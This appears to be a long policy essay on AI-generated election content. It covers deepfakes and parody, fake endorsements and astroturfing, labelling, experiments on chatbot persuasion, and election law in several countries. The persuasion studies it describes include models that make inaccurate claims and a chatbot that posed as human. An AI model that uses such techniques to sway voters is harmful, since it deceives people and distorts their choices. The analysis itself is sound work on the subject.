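The assistant should judge the parody as it would appear away from the website. People have mistaken the Babylon Bee's headlines for real news, and fact-checkers have investigated them. Readers who visit the site know what it publishes, but a screenshot of a picture in a group chat may lack the site's name and the joke in the headline.

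Montana's mailers are a hard case. The commissioner found them outlandish, but people do hold pride flags, and a voter could easily believe Carlson had held one. Under the test here, an assistant should decline to make an unlabelled, realistic version. It could offer a caricature, or a photo with a caption stating that the flag is fake. A company can require this even though Montana may not be able to require it of Bartel.

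Reviewers will disagree about some parodies, as California and Volokh did about the Harris video. In doubtful cases, a short label is better than a refusal. The label may weaken the joke, but the user can choose its wording and placement, or get a more obviously absurd version without one. Under California's law, by contrast, a satirist had to choose between a full-screen notice and a lawsuit.

Consent matters when a fake isn't a joke. A campaign may want to clone its candidate's voice to deliver her speech in Spanish. If she agrees and the translation is accurate, the audio conveys what she said, and a brief note can explain that AI translated it. Without her consent, the campaign is impersonating her. An assistant can't confirm consent from the user's word alone, so a company that offers voice cloning should ask the person being cloned to record a short confirmation.

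Requiring consent for parody would let politicians block jokes about themselves. Consent also doesn't excuse every fake. Whitlock might approve a realistic video of herself filling sandbags during a flood when she was actually on holiday, but it would still deceive voters, who never consented to that.

### Invented supporters and hidden sponsors

A message can also mislead people about who is speaking or who supports it. O'Brien's image of Trump is an invented endorsement, as is a flyer that puts a newspaper's logo above praise the paper never printed. Endorsements are fairly easy to check, because the people and organisations that give them usually want the public to know. If an assistant can't find one, it should ask the user for a source. Private citizens' endorsements may not appear online, so a campaign's word that a local baker supports it should normally be enough.

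Fake personas are harder to judge. Viewers accept actors in ads, and an AI-generated nurse walking down a corridor isn't much different. But if she gives a name and describes the night her hospital ran out of beds, the ad presents her as a witness to something that may not have happened. A campaign could instead find a real nurse, or have a narrator give the hospital's figures. If the story is based on real events, the campaign could also tell viewers that it is a dramatisation of them.

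Astroturfing fakes the testimony of many people at once. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net-neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million comments in favour of keeping the rules, using invented names. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted more than 8.5 million for repeal, using real people's names without their permission.

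Ghostwriting is different because a real person adopts the words. When Whitlock reads a speech that her aide or an assistant drafted, voters learn what she is willing to say and can hold her to it. The same goes for a retired teacher who signs an op-ed that an assistant helped her write. An assistant doesn't need to ask either of them to credit it.

Shared templates are also honest if real people sign them. When a tenants' group drafts a letter about rent and three hundred tenants choose to send it, a councillor can correctly conclude that three hundred people care enough to sign. She may choose to give identical letters less weight than personal ones.

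An assistant could take that decision away from her by rewriting the template three hundred ways, so that each letter looks as though a tenant composed it alone. The tenants would have signed the letters without putting in the effort the letters suggest. The assistant should help tenants who want to put their own reasons in their letters, and each tenant should approve the final text. It shouldn't invent a sick child or a leaking roof to make a letter more moving.

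A policy also has to allow anonymity. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay signed the Federalist Papers "Publius", and readers knew it was a pen name. Someone who fears her landlord or employer may have a good reason to leave her name off a leaflet. Doing so withholds information about her without inventing a supporter. She deceives readers if she uses ten pen names to pass as ten people who agree, or claims to be a nurse when she isn't.

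Concealed sponsorship falls somewhere in between. Suppose developers pay for a website called Neighbours for Fair Growth, which praises Whitlock, and present it as the work of local volunteers. Every sentence about her may be true, but residents would probably read the site differently if they knew who was paying. The assistant should refuse to write the claim about volunteers. If the site only leaves out its funding, the assistant should suggest a line that names the developers, and insist on one where the law requires it.

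An assistant often can't tell who is paying for a message, and it shouldn't question every user about their funding, but it can act on what the user reveals. "Make it sound like it comes from ordinary parents, not the company" is a request to deceive, while "make it sound less stiff" is not. An AI company can also look for one source using many accounts to pose as different people, which a single conversation won't reveal.

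### Labels, watermarks and cartoons

A label helps only if viewers see and understand it. "Made with AI" describes how someone produced a video but not whether the event happened, so it applies equally to an AI-generated sunrise and a fabricated confession. "Dramatisation: Senator Whitlock did not say this" is more useful. Montana's wording makes a speaker announce that her ad shows "speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". This is hard to follow and makes her sound like a liar even when she isn't.

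Labels can also get lost when a video is shared. Kohls described his Harris video as a parody when he posted it, but Elon Musk shared it with his far larger audience without saying so. A label inside the picture is harder to lose than one in a caption, but anyone with basic editing software can crop it out. So a label shouldn't excuse a realistic fake that would do serious harm without one, such as a clip of Whitlock confessing to a crime.

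Provenance marks are harder to see but can be harder to remove. OpenAI adds two kinds to its images. SynthID is an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot. C2PA is a standard for attaching signed data about an image's origin. This data can contain more detail than a watermark, but it can disappear when someone copies the image or uploads it to another site. OpenAI is also testing a public tool that checks images for both.

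These marks are likely to help journalists and platforms more than voters, few of whom will run a picture from a group chat through a checking tool. A missing mark proves little, because the picture may come from another company's model or one run on someone's own computer. A mark doesn't prove deception either. If a campaign uses AI to brighten a genuine photo of Whitlock with the developers, she might point to the watermark and call the photo fake. Marks also can't show who paid for an image, and OpenAI's marks don't cover text, so they wouldn't help with the three hundred letters.

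On October 20, 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI began responding to some requests for realistic pictures with cartoons. The change applies to images that depict election interference or may discourage voting. A user who asks for a photo of officials burning ballots now gets an illustration, which people are less likely to mistake for evidence. OpenAI says this leaves room for illustrations and social commentary.

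This is better than a flat refusal because the user can still make her point. It also doesn't require the assistant to guess her motives. It denies a hoaxer the realism she wanted without hindering an editorial cartoonist. A county clerk who needs realistic pictures to train poll workers is worse off, although a drawing will often be good enough.

A cartoon of a ballot box with the wrong election date on it would mislead voters as effectively as a photo would, and OpenAI notes that its bans on election interference and demobilisation apply to cartoons too. A determined user could also ask another company's model to turn the cartoon into a photo.

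OpenAI's announcement doesn't extend the change to fakes of candidates in general, so it wouldn't necessarily cover the image of Whitlock on the yacht, where nobody is interfering with an election or discouraging anyone from voting. A company could reasonably make stylised images the default for images like that too, and reserve realistic ones for scenes that nobody would mistake for a record of real events, or for people who have agreed to appear.

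## Honest persuasion at scale: targeting, automation and the assistant's own influence

Suppose Dana Whitlock's opponents want to send 50,000 letters about her votes for the sales tax. Every figure would be correct, the campaign's name would be at the top, and an assistant would write a different letter for each household. The rules on voting procedures, false claims and fabricated media would allow all of these letters. OpenAI would still refuse to write them because of its limit on scale, while Anthropic's current policy allows them.

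A company that wants its AI to refuse to write honest political letters needs an objection other than deception. It could object that AI makes the letters too cheap to produce, too personal or too convincing. Nobody disputes that they are cheap. Researchers have tested the other two objections on more than 100,000 people, mostly by having them chat with an AI rather than read letters.

### How far a chatbot moves opinion

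The largest experiments took place in Britain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 adults chat with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that nobody had tried to persuade. The most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people by almost 12 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

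Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Training could matter more than size. The researchers built a second model to predict which replies would change minds, then used it to choose the best of at least twelve candidates at each turn. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

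The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from political psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than just telling the model to be persuasive.

The extra facts were often wrong. Across all experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to focus on information, however, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. About 30% of claims were inaccurate in the combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated would be most persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a model asked for enough facts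 will eventually run out of good ones.

The falsehoods themselves didn't seem to help, though. One model, when told to make facts up, made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A company can therefore require accuracy without making an honest campaign much less persuasive, provided the campaign has enough true things to say.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI models could persuade voters about candidates as well as policies. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely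 Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The larger shift was roughly four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020.

The same experiment moved opposition voters by about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. Rand says in *Studies* (2025), an AFP report in The Star, that roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries changed how they said they would vote. Americans seldom did, likely in part because few of them still had an open mind about Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports another double-digit effect on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. School-board races and local tax measures may resemble that measure more than a presidential election.

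### Newer models, expert rivals and fading effects

Two earlier experiments had found chatbots no more persuasive than videos by human advocates, including real campaign ads. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people and found that newer models did better. In the first, a video by a human advocate raised the share of participants who would let undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3. The paper only partly confirmed the British result about facts. The same fact-heavy instructions made little difference on average and cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7.

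Short videos are fairly weak competition for AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

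Debaters coached to compete with the AI still did worse than it did. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come mostly from making more claims in the same conversation.

A month after the 2025 British chats with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. In the contest with debaters, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that wanted the full benefit would have to reach voters shortly before they voted, when opponents have the least time to reply.

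Getting people to act is also different from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a chat with an AI raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed the most opinions were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to turn out its supporters than to win new ones. However, voting can take much longer than signing a petition, so the effect on turnout may be different.

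### Fifty thousand letters or one good one

The evidence so far suggests that microtargeting adds little to persuasion, despite the worry that a campaign could find the one argument each voter can't resist. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each participant's starting opinion and the reasons behind it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the typical effect, and no method added more than one point. Few campaigns know a voter's reasons for an opinion, so they would have less information for tailoring their letters.

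Studies of written messages have mostly found no clear advantage in tailoring them to the reader. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one on divisive US issues. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts collected ten facts about each participant that a campaign might find in a voter database, such as occupation, religion and party. Some participants then read a message that GPT-4 had tailored to those facts, some read one tailored to the wrong facts, and others read the best general message. Tailoring brought no advantage. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts stressed that they had tried only one model and one way of instructing it, and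 that they expected other experiments to find gains.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested AI-written appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in its second study but not in its first, and wrongly personalised appeals did worse than generic ones in both. This is a practical problem for campaigns, because a letter about hospital funding that addresses someone as a nurse may do worse than a generic one if she left nursing six years ago. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) matched ads to people's personalities rather than their demographics. The matched ads remained more persuasive even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

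So personality matching may deserve more concern than a letter that mentions someone's job. But on most of this evidence, a campaign would lose little by sending everyone its best letter, and many campaigns already know how to find that letter by testing. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 ads that 51 US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 respondents in 2018 and 2020. A ban on microtargeting wouldn't prevent much persuasion, so the case for one has to rest mainly on privacy and on what voters can see.

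### From a paid survey to a real campaign

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part for money, and most of them read what was on the screen. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), those in the Nature study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Voters at home can close the window, and they hear from the other side, whereas each participant heard from only one persuader.

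Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They spent about $200 on Meta ads inviting people to chat with one, and 55 people wrote to it. A second set of ads offered a dollar for taking part, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw them wrote at least two messages. If one in a hundred people who see an ad talks to the chatbot, and it moves each of them by ten points, the average shift among everyone who saw the ad is a tenth of a point.

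The researchers estimated that winning a vote would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary video ads. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions that the chatbot keeps its full survey effect in the real world and that the video keeps only 1% of its own, the lowest estimate from a panel of twelve experts. With the panel's median estimate of 14%, the video would have cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot. The study is therefore better evidence that few people will talk to a campaign chatbot than that chatbots are a cheap way to win votes.

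*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a related argument. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. A dull message can therefore matter more than a brilliant one if far more people see it. If that's right, a company worried about large effects should pay more attention to how a campaign distributes its messages than to how well an assistant writes them.

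AI outreach could still work despite this evidence. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to text back and forth with voters, and a text from a candidate may get more replies than a university's ad. But survey results can't show how many votes these conversations will change.

### Should a company limit honest persuasion?

One good argument for limiting targeted persuasion is that rivals can't answer messages they never see. A candidate can respond to a billboard the next day. But if 50,000 households each get a different letter, she may not learn until after the election that some letters stressed her vote on grocery taxes and others her record on rent. The campaign can then escape the scrutiny it would get on television, even if every letter is accurate.

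Errors also multiply at scale. In the contest with debaters, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If a campaign chatbot held 50,000 such conversations and got one claim in twenty wrong, voters would hear more than 90,000 false claims. They might not notice, since Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly people felt lied to.

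Campaigns can also flood voters with messages. A voter who gets ten chatty campaign texts a day may stop reading her texts altogether, including the county's notice that her polling place has moved. No single campaign has much reason to send fewer, since the others would keep sending theirs.

Access to the best models may also be unequal, because richer campaigns can afford more of it. Even if everyone had the same access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models can be used to argue for. This second risk is an argument against some limits, because each extra refusal gives a company more influence over political debate.

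Limits on scale also help campaigns that have other ways to reach people. An incumbent has staff, a mailing list, a familiar name and perhaps a budget for testing ads, while the volunteers campaigning against her may have only a laptop. A campaign could use an open model instead of the assistant, but a professional consultant is more likely to have the skills to set one up and train it to persuade.

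Voters can lose as well. Much political advertising is already selective, so an accurate AI-written letter might improve on the leaflet it replaces. A voter may also prefer a chatbot that answers her question about the grocery exemption to a slogan that doesn't mention it.

The argument about effectiveness is harder to settle. People don't usually think an honest argument becomes wrong because it convinces more listeners, but an AI that produces 300 words in a second may convince partly by wearing people out. Hackenburg and colleagues' data fit several explanations. Each claim may persuade people a little more, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Persuasion of that last kind would be closer to a trick than to reasoning. On the other hand, opinions formed without much thought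 tend to fade faster, and the AI's effect faded no faster than the human persuaders' did.

That isn't enough evidence to justify refusing the 50,000 letters, particularly since they are static text and most of the large effects come from conversation. It would be better for the company to attach conditions to bulk work. It could require the campaign to check the facts that all the letters share, put its name on each one, and publish the different versions where Whitlock and reporters can read them. Publication would address hidden messages more directly than a ban, and EU law on political advertising already uses a similar idea. The company can't always tell whether a campaign has kept its promise, but rivals can report a letter that doesn't appear in the published set.

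### Where a threshold could go

A company that wants either a limit or extra conditions has to decide when they start. The table compares four triggers.

| Trigger | Honest work it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | A writer revising one op-ed thirty times; a teacher preparing sample speeches for a debating class | One template that a campaign's own software sends to 50,000 people |
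| Use of personal data | A reply to a voter who mentioned her disabled son; a letter to tenants about their own building | A general message that an advertising platform shows only to chosen groups |
| Automatic sending | A tenants' group inviting forty members to a rally; a disabled organiser who uses an AI agent to send email | Text that staff copy into another mailing program |
| Undisclosed bots | A staff member who uses suggested replies but reads and sends each one | A bot that admits to being an AI and then misleads people |

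A message count is the easiest trigger to measure, but also the easiest to avoid, because a user can split the work among ten accounts. It also doesn't distinguish drafts from messages that are sent, so it would flag a writer who asks for many revisions before it flagged a consultant who sends one good template to many people. A company can use the count to decide which accounts to review, but shouldn't refuse anyone on the number alone.

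A rule on personal data should depend on where the data came from and how sensitive they are. If a voter writes to a candidate about her son's disability, she expects the reply to mention it. She would be right to object if the campaign had guessed the diagnosis from her shopping. OpenAI already restricts using its tools to infer sensitive attributes about people, a sensible restriction for any company that otherwise allows targeting. Given Carrella's results, the restriction should cover personality profiles that a campaign builds without asking voters. Using a voter's language, district or polling place seems harmless by comparison.

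Automatic sending is a better trigger for extra conditions, because one mistake can reach thousands of people before anybody notices. The company can detect this when a campaign connects the model to a mailing tool. But forty invitations to members who signed up for them don't need the same treatment as 50,000 letters to strangers. Applying the conditions only to automatic sending above a high minimum number of recipients would exempt most small groups.

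Only the last trigger justifies an outright ban. Somebody chatting with a campaign should know whether she is talking to a person or a machine, and hardly any honest campaign needs her to be mistaken about that. Disclosure also seems to reduce persuasion very little. Chen and colleagues ran experiments in 2025 in which the same chatbot introduced itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human, and it was equally persuasive either way.

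For the same reason, disclosure won't protect voters who find an AI's arguments overwhelming, but it does let them choose whether to talk to one. People may also care about that choice for reasons unrelated to being persuaded. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) studied "persuasion and AI penalties" by asking people to imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot was trying to change their opinion.

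A company could also slow campaign chatbots down, as the researchers did. Short replies with a pause between them would remove most of the advantage that AI had over the debaters. But they would annoy a voter who had asked for the details of a tax plan, and a slow bot can still talk to thousands of people at once. A milder option would be to let the voter choose short or long answers.

### When the assistant is the one influencing the user

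A campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot, but hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose assistants each week, and some of them ask about politics. Unlike the participants in the Nature study, they have no reason to expect an attempt to persuade them. Many also come back every day, and nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain an effect that otherwise fades. So the strongest reason to worry about AI persuasion applies to the assistant's own answers, which most rules on campaigning don't cover.

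In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI includes a principle called "Seeking the Truth Together". Under this principle, OpenAI says ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. OpenAI also tells the assistant not to pursue its own agenda, and lists selective emphasis and refusing to engage with controversial topics as possible ways of steering a user. Refusing therefore isn't automatically neutral, since an assistant that discussed the case for a sales tax but called the case against it too political would be taking a side.

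Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used to train Claude, contains similar guidance. Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions, avoid loaded terms and, by default, keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It may decline to share them even if a user asks. The constitution also warns against false balance, such as presenting two sides of a question that the evidence has settled. It suggests that Claude check for manipulation by asking whether it would be comfortable telling the person how it was influencing them.

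The retired teacher's op-ed passes that check easily because she chose the side herself. Anthropic's constitution distinguishes persuasive writing that a user requests from sincere assertion, much as nobody accuses a speechwriter of lying about her own opinions. OpenAI's phrase "with the user in control" has the same effect. The assistant would steer her more if it slipped in two paragraphs for the tax that she hadn't asked for. It can tell her separately that the tax's supporters will bring up school funding, so she can prepare an answer.

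Both kinds of work can come up in one conversation. Suppose the teacher reads the finished draft and asks, "So is this tax really a bad idea?" She is no longer asking for advocacy. If the assistant repeated the op-ed's best lines, it would be persuading her with arguments it had chosen for their effect on other people. It should tell her that the draft left out the other side, explain what the tax would pay for and who would bear the cost, and let her decide. The assistant doesn't work for the campaign against the tax, so it should answer this way even though the campaign may lose a volunteer.

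The experiments suggest that this kind of balance takes more than a polite tone. If people respond to the number of claims, an assistant that gives nine true facts against the tax and two for it may change their views, even though it never recommends a vote. When both sides have serious arguments, the assistant should give them similar space and detail, but it shouldn't pad the weaker side to make the totals match. Short answers also limit how large the imbalance can get.

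Bias can also be unintentional. In all three countries in the Nature study, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told them to stick to facts. Two users who ask for opposing op-eds might therefore get drafts of different quality. The assistant should check both drafts with equal care, and the company should compare the results, because neither user will see the other's draft.

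The voter's expectations of a campaign chatbot should count for more than the campaign's, because the bot is trying to change her opinion. The bot should tell her at the start that it is an AI and which campaign it speaks for. It can then argue for its side as openly as a canvasser wearing a badge. But if she asks when the polls close or whether a tax covers groceries, either campaign's bot should give her the same answer.

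## Adapting the policy to different countries

An assistant that tells an American voter which candidate to choose almost certainly breaks no law. Brazil's election rules have prohibited the same answer since March 2026, even if the voter asks for it. A company that offers one assistant in both countries has to decide whether to follow Brazil's rule everywhere, only in Brazil, or not at all.

### One false accusation under eight sets of rules

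Suppose a user asks, a week before an election, for a post saying that a candidate, Dana Whitlock, took a bribe from property developers, and for a realistic AI-made clip of her pocketing an envelope of cash. The user knows that neither event happened. US courts have mostly stopped governments from punishing false campaign claims and have blocked several deepfake laws, but many other democracies still enforce such laws. The table shows how the law would apply if Whitlock's election were held in other countries. It omits defamation law, although she could sue for defamation in nearly all of them.

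| Where | The written accusation | The clip |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Illegal under section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 | Probably illegal under the same section |
| Canada | Illegal under section 91 of the Canada Elections Act, because it accuses her of a crime | Probably illegal if it conveys the same accusation |
| Australia, federal elections | Outside the ban on misleading voters | Outside the same ban |
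| South Australia, state elections | Illegal in an electoral advertisement | Illegal in an advertisement that presents it as fact |
| South Korea | A crime | A crime in the 90 days before the vote, even with a label |
| Singapore | A crime if likely to influence the election; officials can also order a correction | A crime in online election advertising during the campaign |
| Brazil | A court can order its removal and fine the speaker | Illegal in campaign advertising |
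| EU law | Member states decide | The publisher must disclose that it is artificial |

Legislatures often amend these laws shortly before a vote, so a company should check the text in force before each election.

Britain's section 106 covers false statements of fact about a candidate's "personal character or conduct". A speaker is not liable if they show that they believed the statement and had reasonable grounds for believing it. In 2010 Phil Woolas, a Labour MP, kept his seat by 103 votes. His leaflets had accused his Liberal Democrat opponent, Elwyn Watkins, of courting extremists who advocated violence against Woolas, and of breaking a promise to live in the constituency. An election court voided the result and barred Woolas from the Commons for three years. The High Court later upheld the findings about extremists but overturned the one about the promise, because it thought that claim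 concerned Watkins's politics rather than his character.

That distinction is hard to apply, since voters may well think that breaking a promise reveals something about character. The remedy was better than a fine, though, because the constituency got to vote again. (Labour won, with a new candidate.)

Canada's law used to have similar wording. In 2018 Parliament replaced it with a list of subjects, such as whether a candidate has broken the law, where she was born and what qualifications she has. Parliament also dropped the word "knowingly". In Canadian Constitution Foundation v. Canada (2021), an Ontario judge struck down the provision because it could punish honest mistakes, and Parliament restored the knowledge requirement a few months later. The list is a useful model for a company because it can check most of the subjects against records.

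In Evans v Crichton-Browne (1981), Australia's High Court held that a federal ban on misleading voters in relation to "the casting of" their votes protects the act of voting, such as filling in the ballot correctly, but does not cover lies that affect whom people choose. Section 113 of South Australia's Electoral Act is much broader. It covers any electoral advertisement with a factual statement that is "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent", including statements about parties and policies. Believing the statement is not a defence for an advertiser who wrote the ad.

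South Australia has had a law on truth in political ads since 1985. Such a law can evidently last, at least when a commissioner reviews ads after they are published and has to defend any disputed decision in court.

South Korea and Singapore ban realistic election fakes only during set periods. South Korea's ban, passed in December 2023, applies in the 90 days before an election. It covers AI-made campaign images, audio and video that are hard to tell from reality, and carries up to seven years in prison. Before those 90 days, such material only needs a label. Singapore's 2024 ban runs from the formal start of the election until the polls close. It covers realistic fakes of candidates, even if they are flattering and the candidate agreed to them.

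South Korea also shows that a law against false statements can threaten a candidate's place on the ballot. In May 2025, about a month before the presidential election, its Supreme Court overturned the acquittal of Lee Jae-myung, the leading candidate, on a charge of lying in an earlier campaign. A final conviction before the vote could have disqualified him. The courts postponed his retrial, and he won the election.

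A company with rules against clearly false accusations and realistic fakes would refuse both of the user's requests in all eight places. Local law matters more when the request is less outrageous. If the user honestly believed a rumour about the bribe, Canada's law wouldn't apply, a British court would ask what grounds the user had, and South Australia's commissioner could still seek a retraction. A clearly labelled clip would satisfy EU law but remain illegal in South Korea.

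### The EU's rules on advertising and AI

The EU has no general ban on lying about candidates. Two of its regulations deal mainly with who paid for a message, whose data a campaign used and whether AI produced the content.

The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since October 10, 2025. Political ads must carry a label with the sponsor's name and a link to details such as the cost and any targeting. Campaigns may use personal data to target online ads only if they collected the data from the voter and the voter explicitly agreed to that use. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political ads there.

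The regulation covers preparing ads as well as publishing them, so a company may have duties under it if it sells campaigns a service built on its assistant. It doesn't cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity, which should protect the retired teacher's op-ed. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply. Small campaigns that relied on those ads lost a cheap way to reach voters, even though the regulation doesn't forbid any of their honest messages.

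Three provisions of the AI Act are relevant, and they apply from different dates. Since February 2, 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It is unclear whether a wasted vote counts as significant harm. A chatbot that hid its purpose while talking people out of voting would be much more likely to fall under the ban than an assistant that drafts a one-sided leaflet.

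The act also treats systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, so their providers must manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. It exempts tools whose output voters don't encounter directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. These duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

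The provider's instructions and terms largely determine whether a system is "intended" for this purpose, so a usage policy can affect an assistant's legal status. A company that forbids campaign chatbots has a good argument that its general assistant isn't high-risk. A campaign that builds such a chatbot anyway may take on the provider's duties. Companies therefore have a legal reason to keep a rule like OpenAI's in Europe, even if they think honest persuasion doesn't harm voters.

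The labelling provisions took effect on August 2, 2026. Providers must tell people that they are talking to an AI unless that is obvious, and must mark synthetic media so that software can detect it. For systems already on the market, legislators agreed to delay the marking duty until December 2, 2026. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, but the disclosure on obvious satire can be unobtrusive enough not to spoil the work, unlike California's full-screen notice.

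### Brazil's rules for the 2026 election

Brazil regulates the assistant's own answers more directly than any of these places. Its Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises elections and judges disputes about them. In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, the election lawyer Fernando Neisser explained that Brazil gave judges this role in 1932 because legislators had an interest in the results. The court issues detailed rules before each election, though Neisser said it can't create new penalties.

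On March 2, 2026, the TSE's judges unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which amended the existing rules on campaign advertising. It bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or "prioritising" candidates or parties, even at a user's request. Their systems may not express opinions, state a preference, or favour or disfavour anyone "directly or indirectly". They also may not make sexual images of candidates or write campaign ads that amount to political violence against women. Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the resolution, said the ban on recommendations was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote.

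The resolution also created a blackout from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. During that time nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new synthetic media that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. Other AI-made campaign material would still be legal, such as a drawing of a sunrise behind a slogan or a speech that an assistant helped to write. Courthouse News described the blackout as a halt to all AI-made campaign material, so a company that relied on press summaries like this one would refuse legal requests.

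Since 2024, Brazil has banned deepfakes in campaigns, defined as synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a real or fictitious person to help or harm a candidate, even if the person agrees. Other AI-made campaign media must carry a notice that names the technology used. The March resolution made these rules easier to enforce. If manipulation is too hard to prove, a judge can require the person accused to show how they made the content and that the information in it is true. Online services must remove unlawful synthetic media without waiting for a court order. They must also file compliance plans, and the TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026) lists generative AI among the services covered.

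The court's reading of the deepfake ban changed during the campaign. In May it upheld a fine of 15,000 Brazilian reais against Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024. He had posted a video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to endorse him. Leitão argued that the video was a crude joke, but the TSE held in *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026) that a fake breaks the rule whether or not it could mislead a voter.

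In July, an AI avatar of former Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro addressed his party's convention and endorsed his son Flávio for president. Jair Bolsonaro was under house arrest and banned from communicating, and the avatar let him campaign anyway, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes*. In September, Brazil's electoral court decided that synthetic media counts as a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a real record, and that the ban on deepfakes covers only campaign advertising, according to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026). The court found nothing to punish in the avatar, according to Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*.

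The September test is better than the May test because it allows obvious jokes like the one Leitão said he was making. But a company that had based its Brazilian rules on the May ruling would have had to rewrite them about a month before the vote.

For written claims, the TSE (2026) ruled in August that political criticism is a value judgment, but that an accusation of specific, checkable conduct needs at least some basis in reality. Under this test, a campaign could say that Whitlock cares more about developers than families, but it could not say without any basis that she took a bribe.

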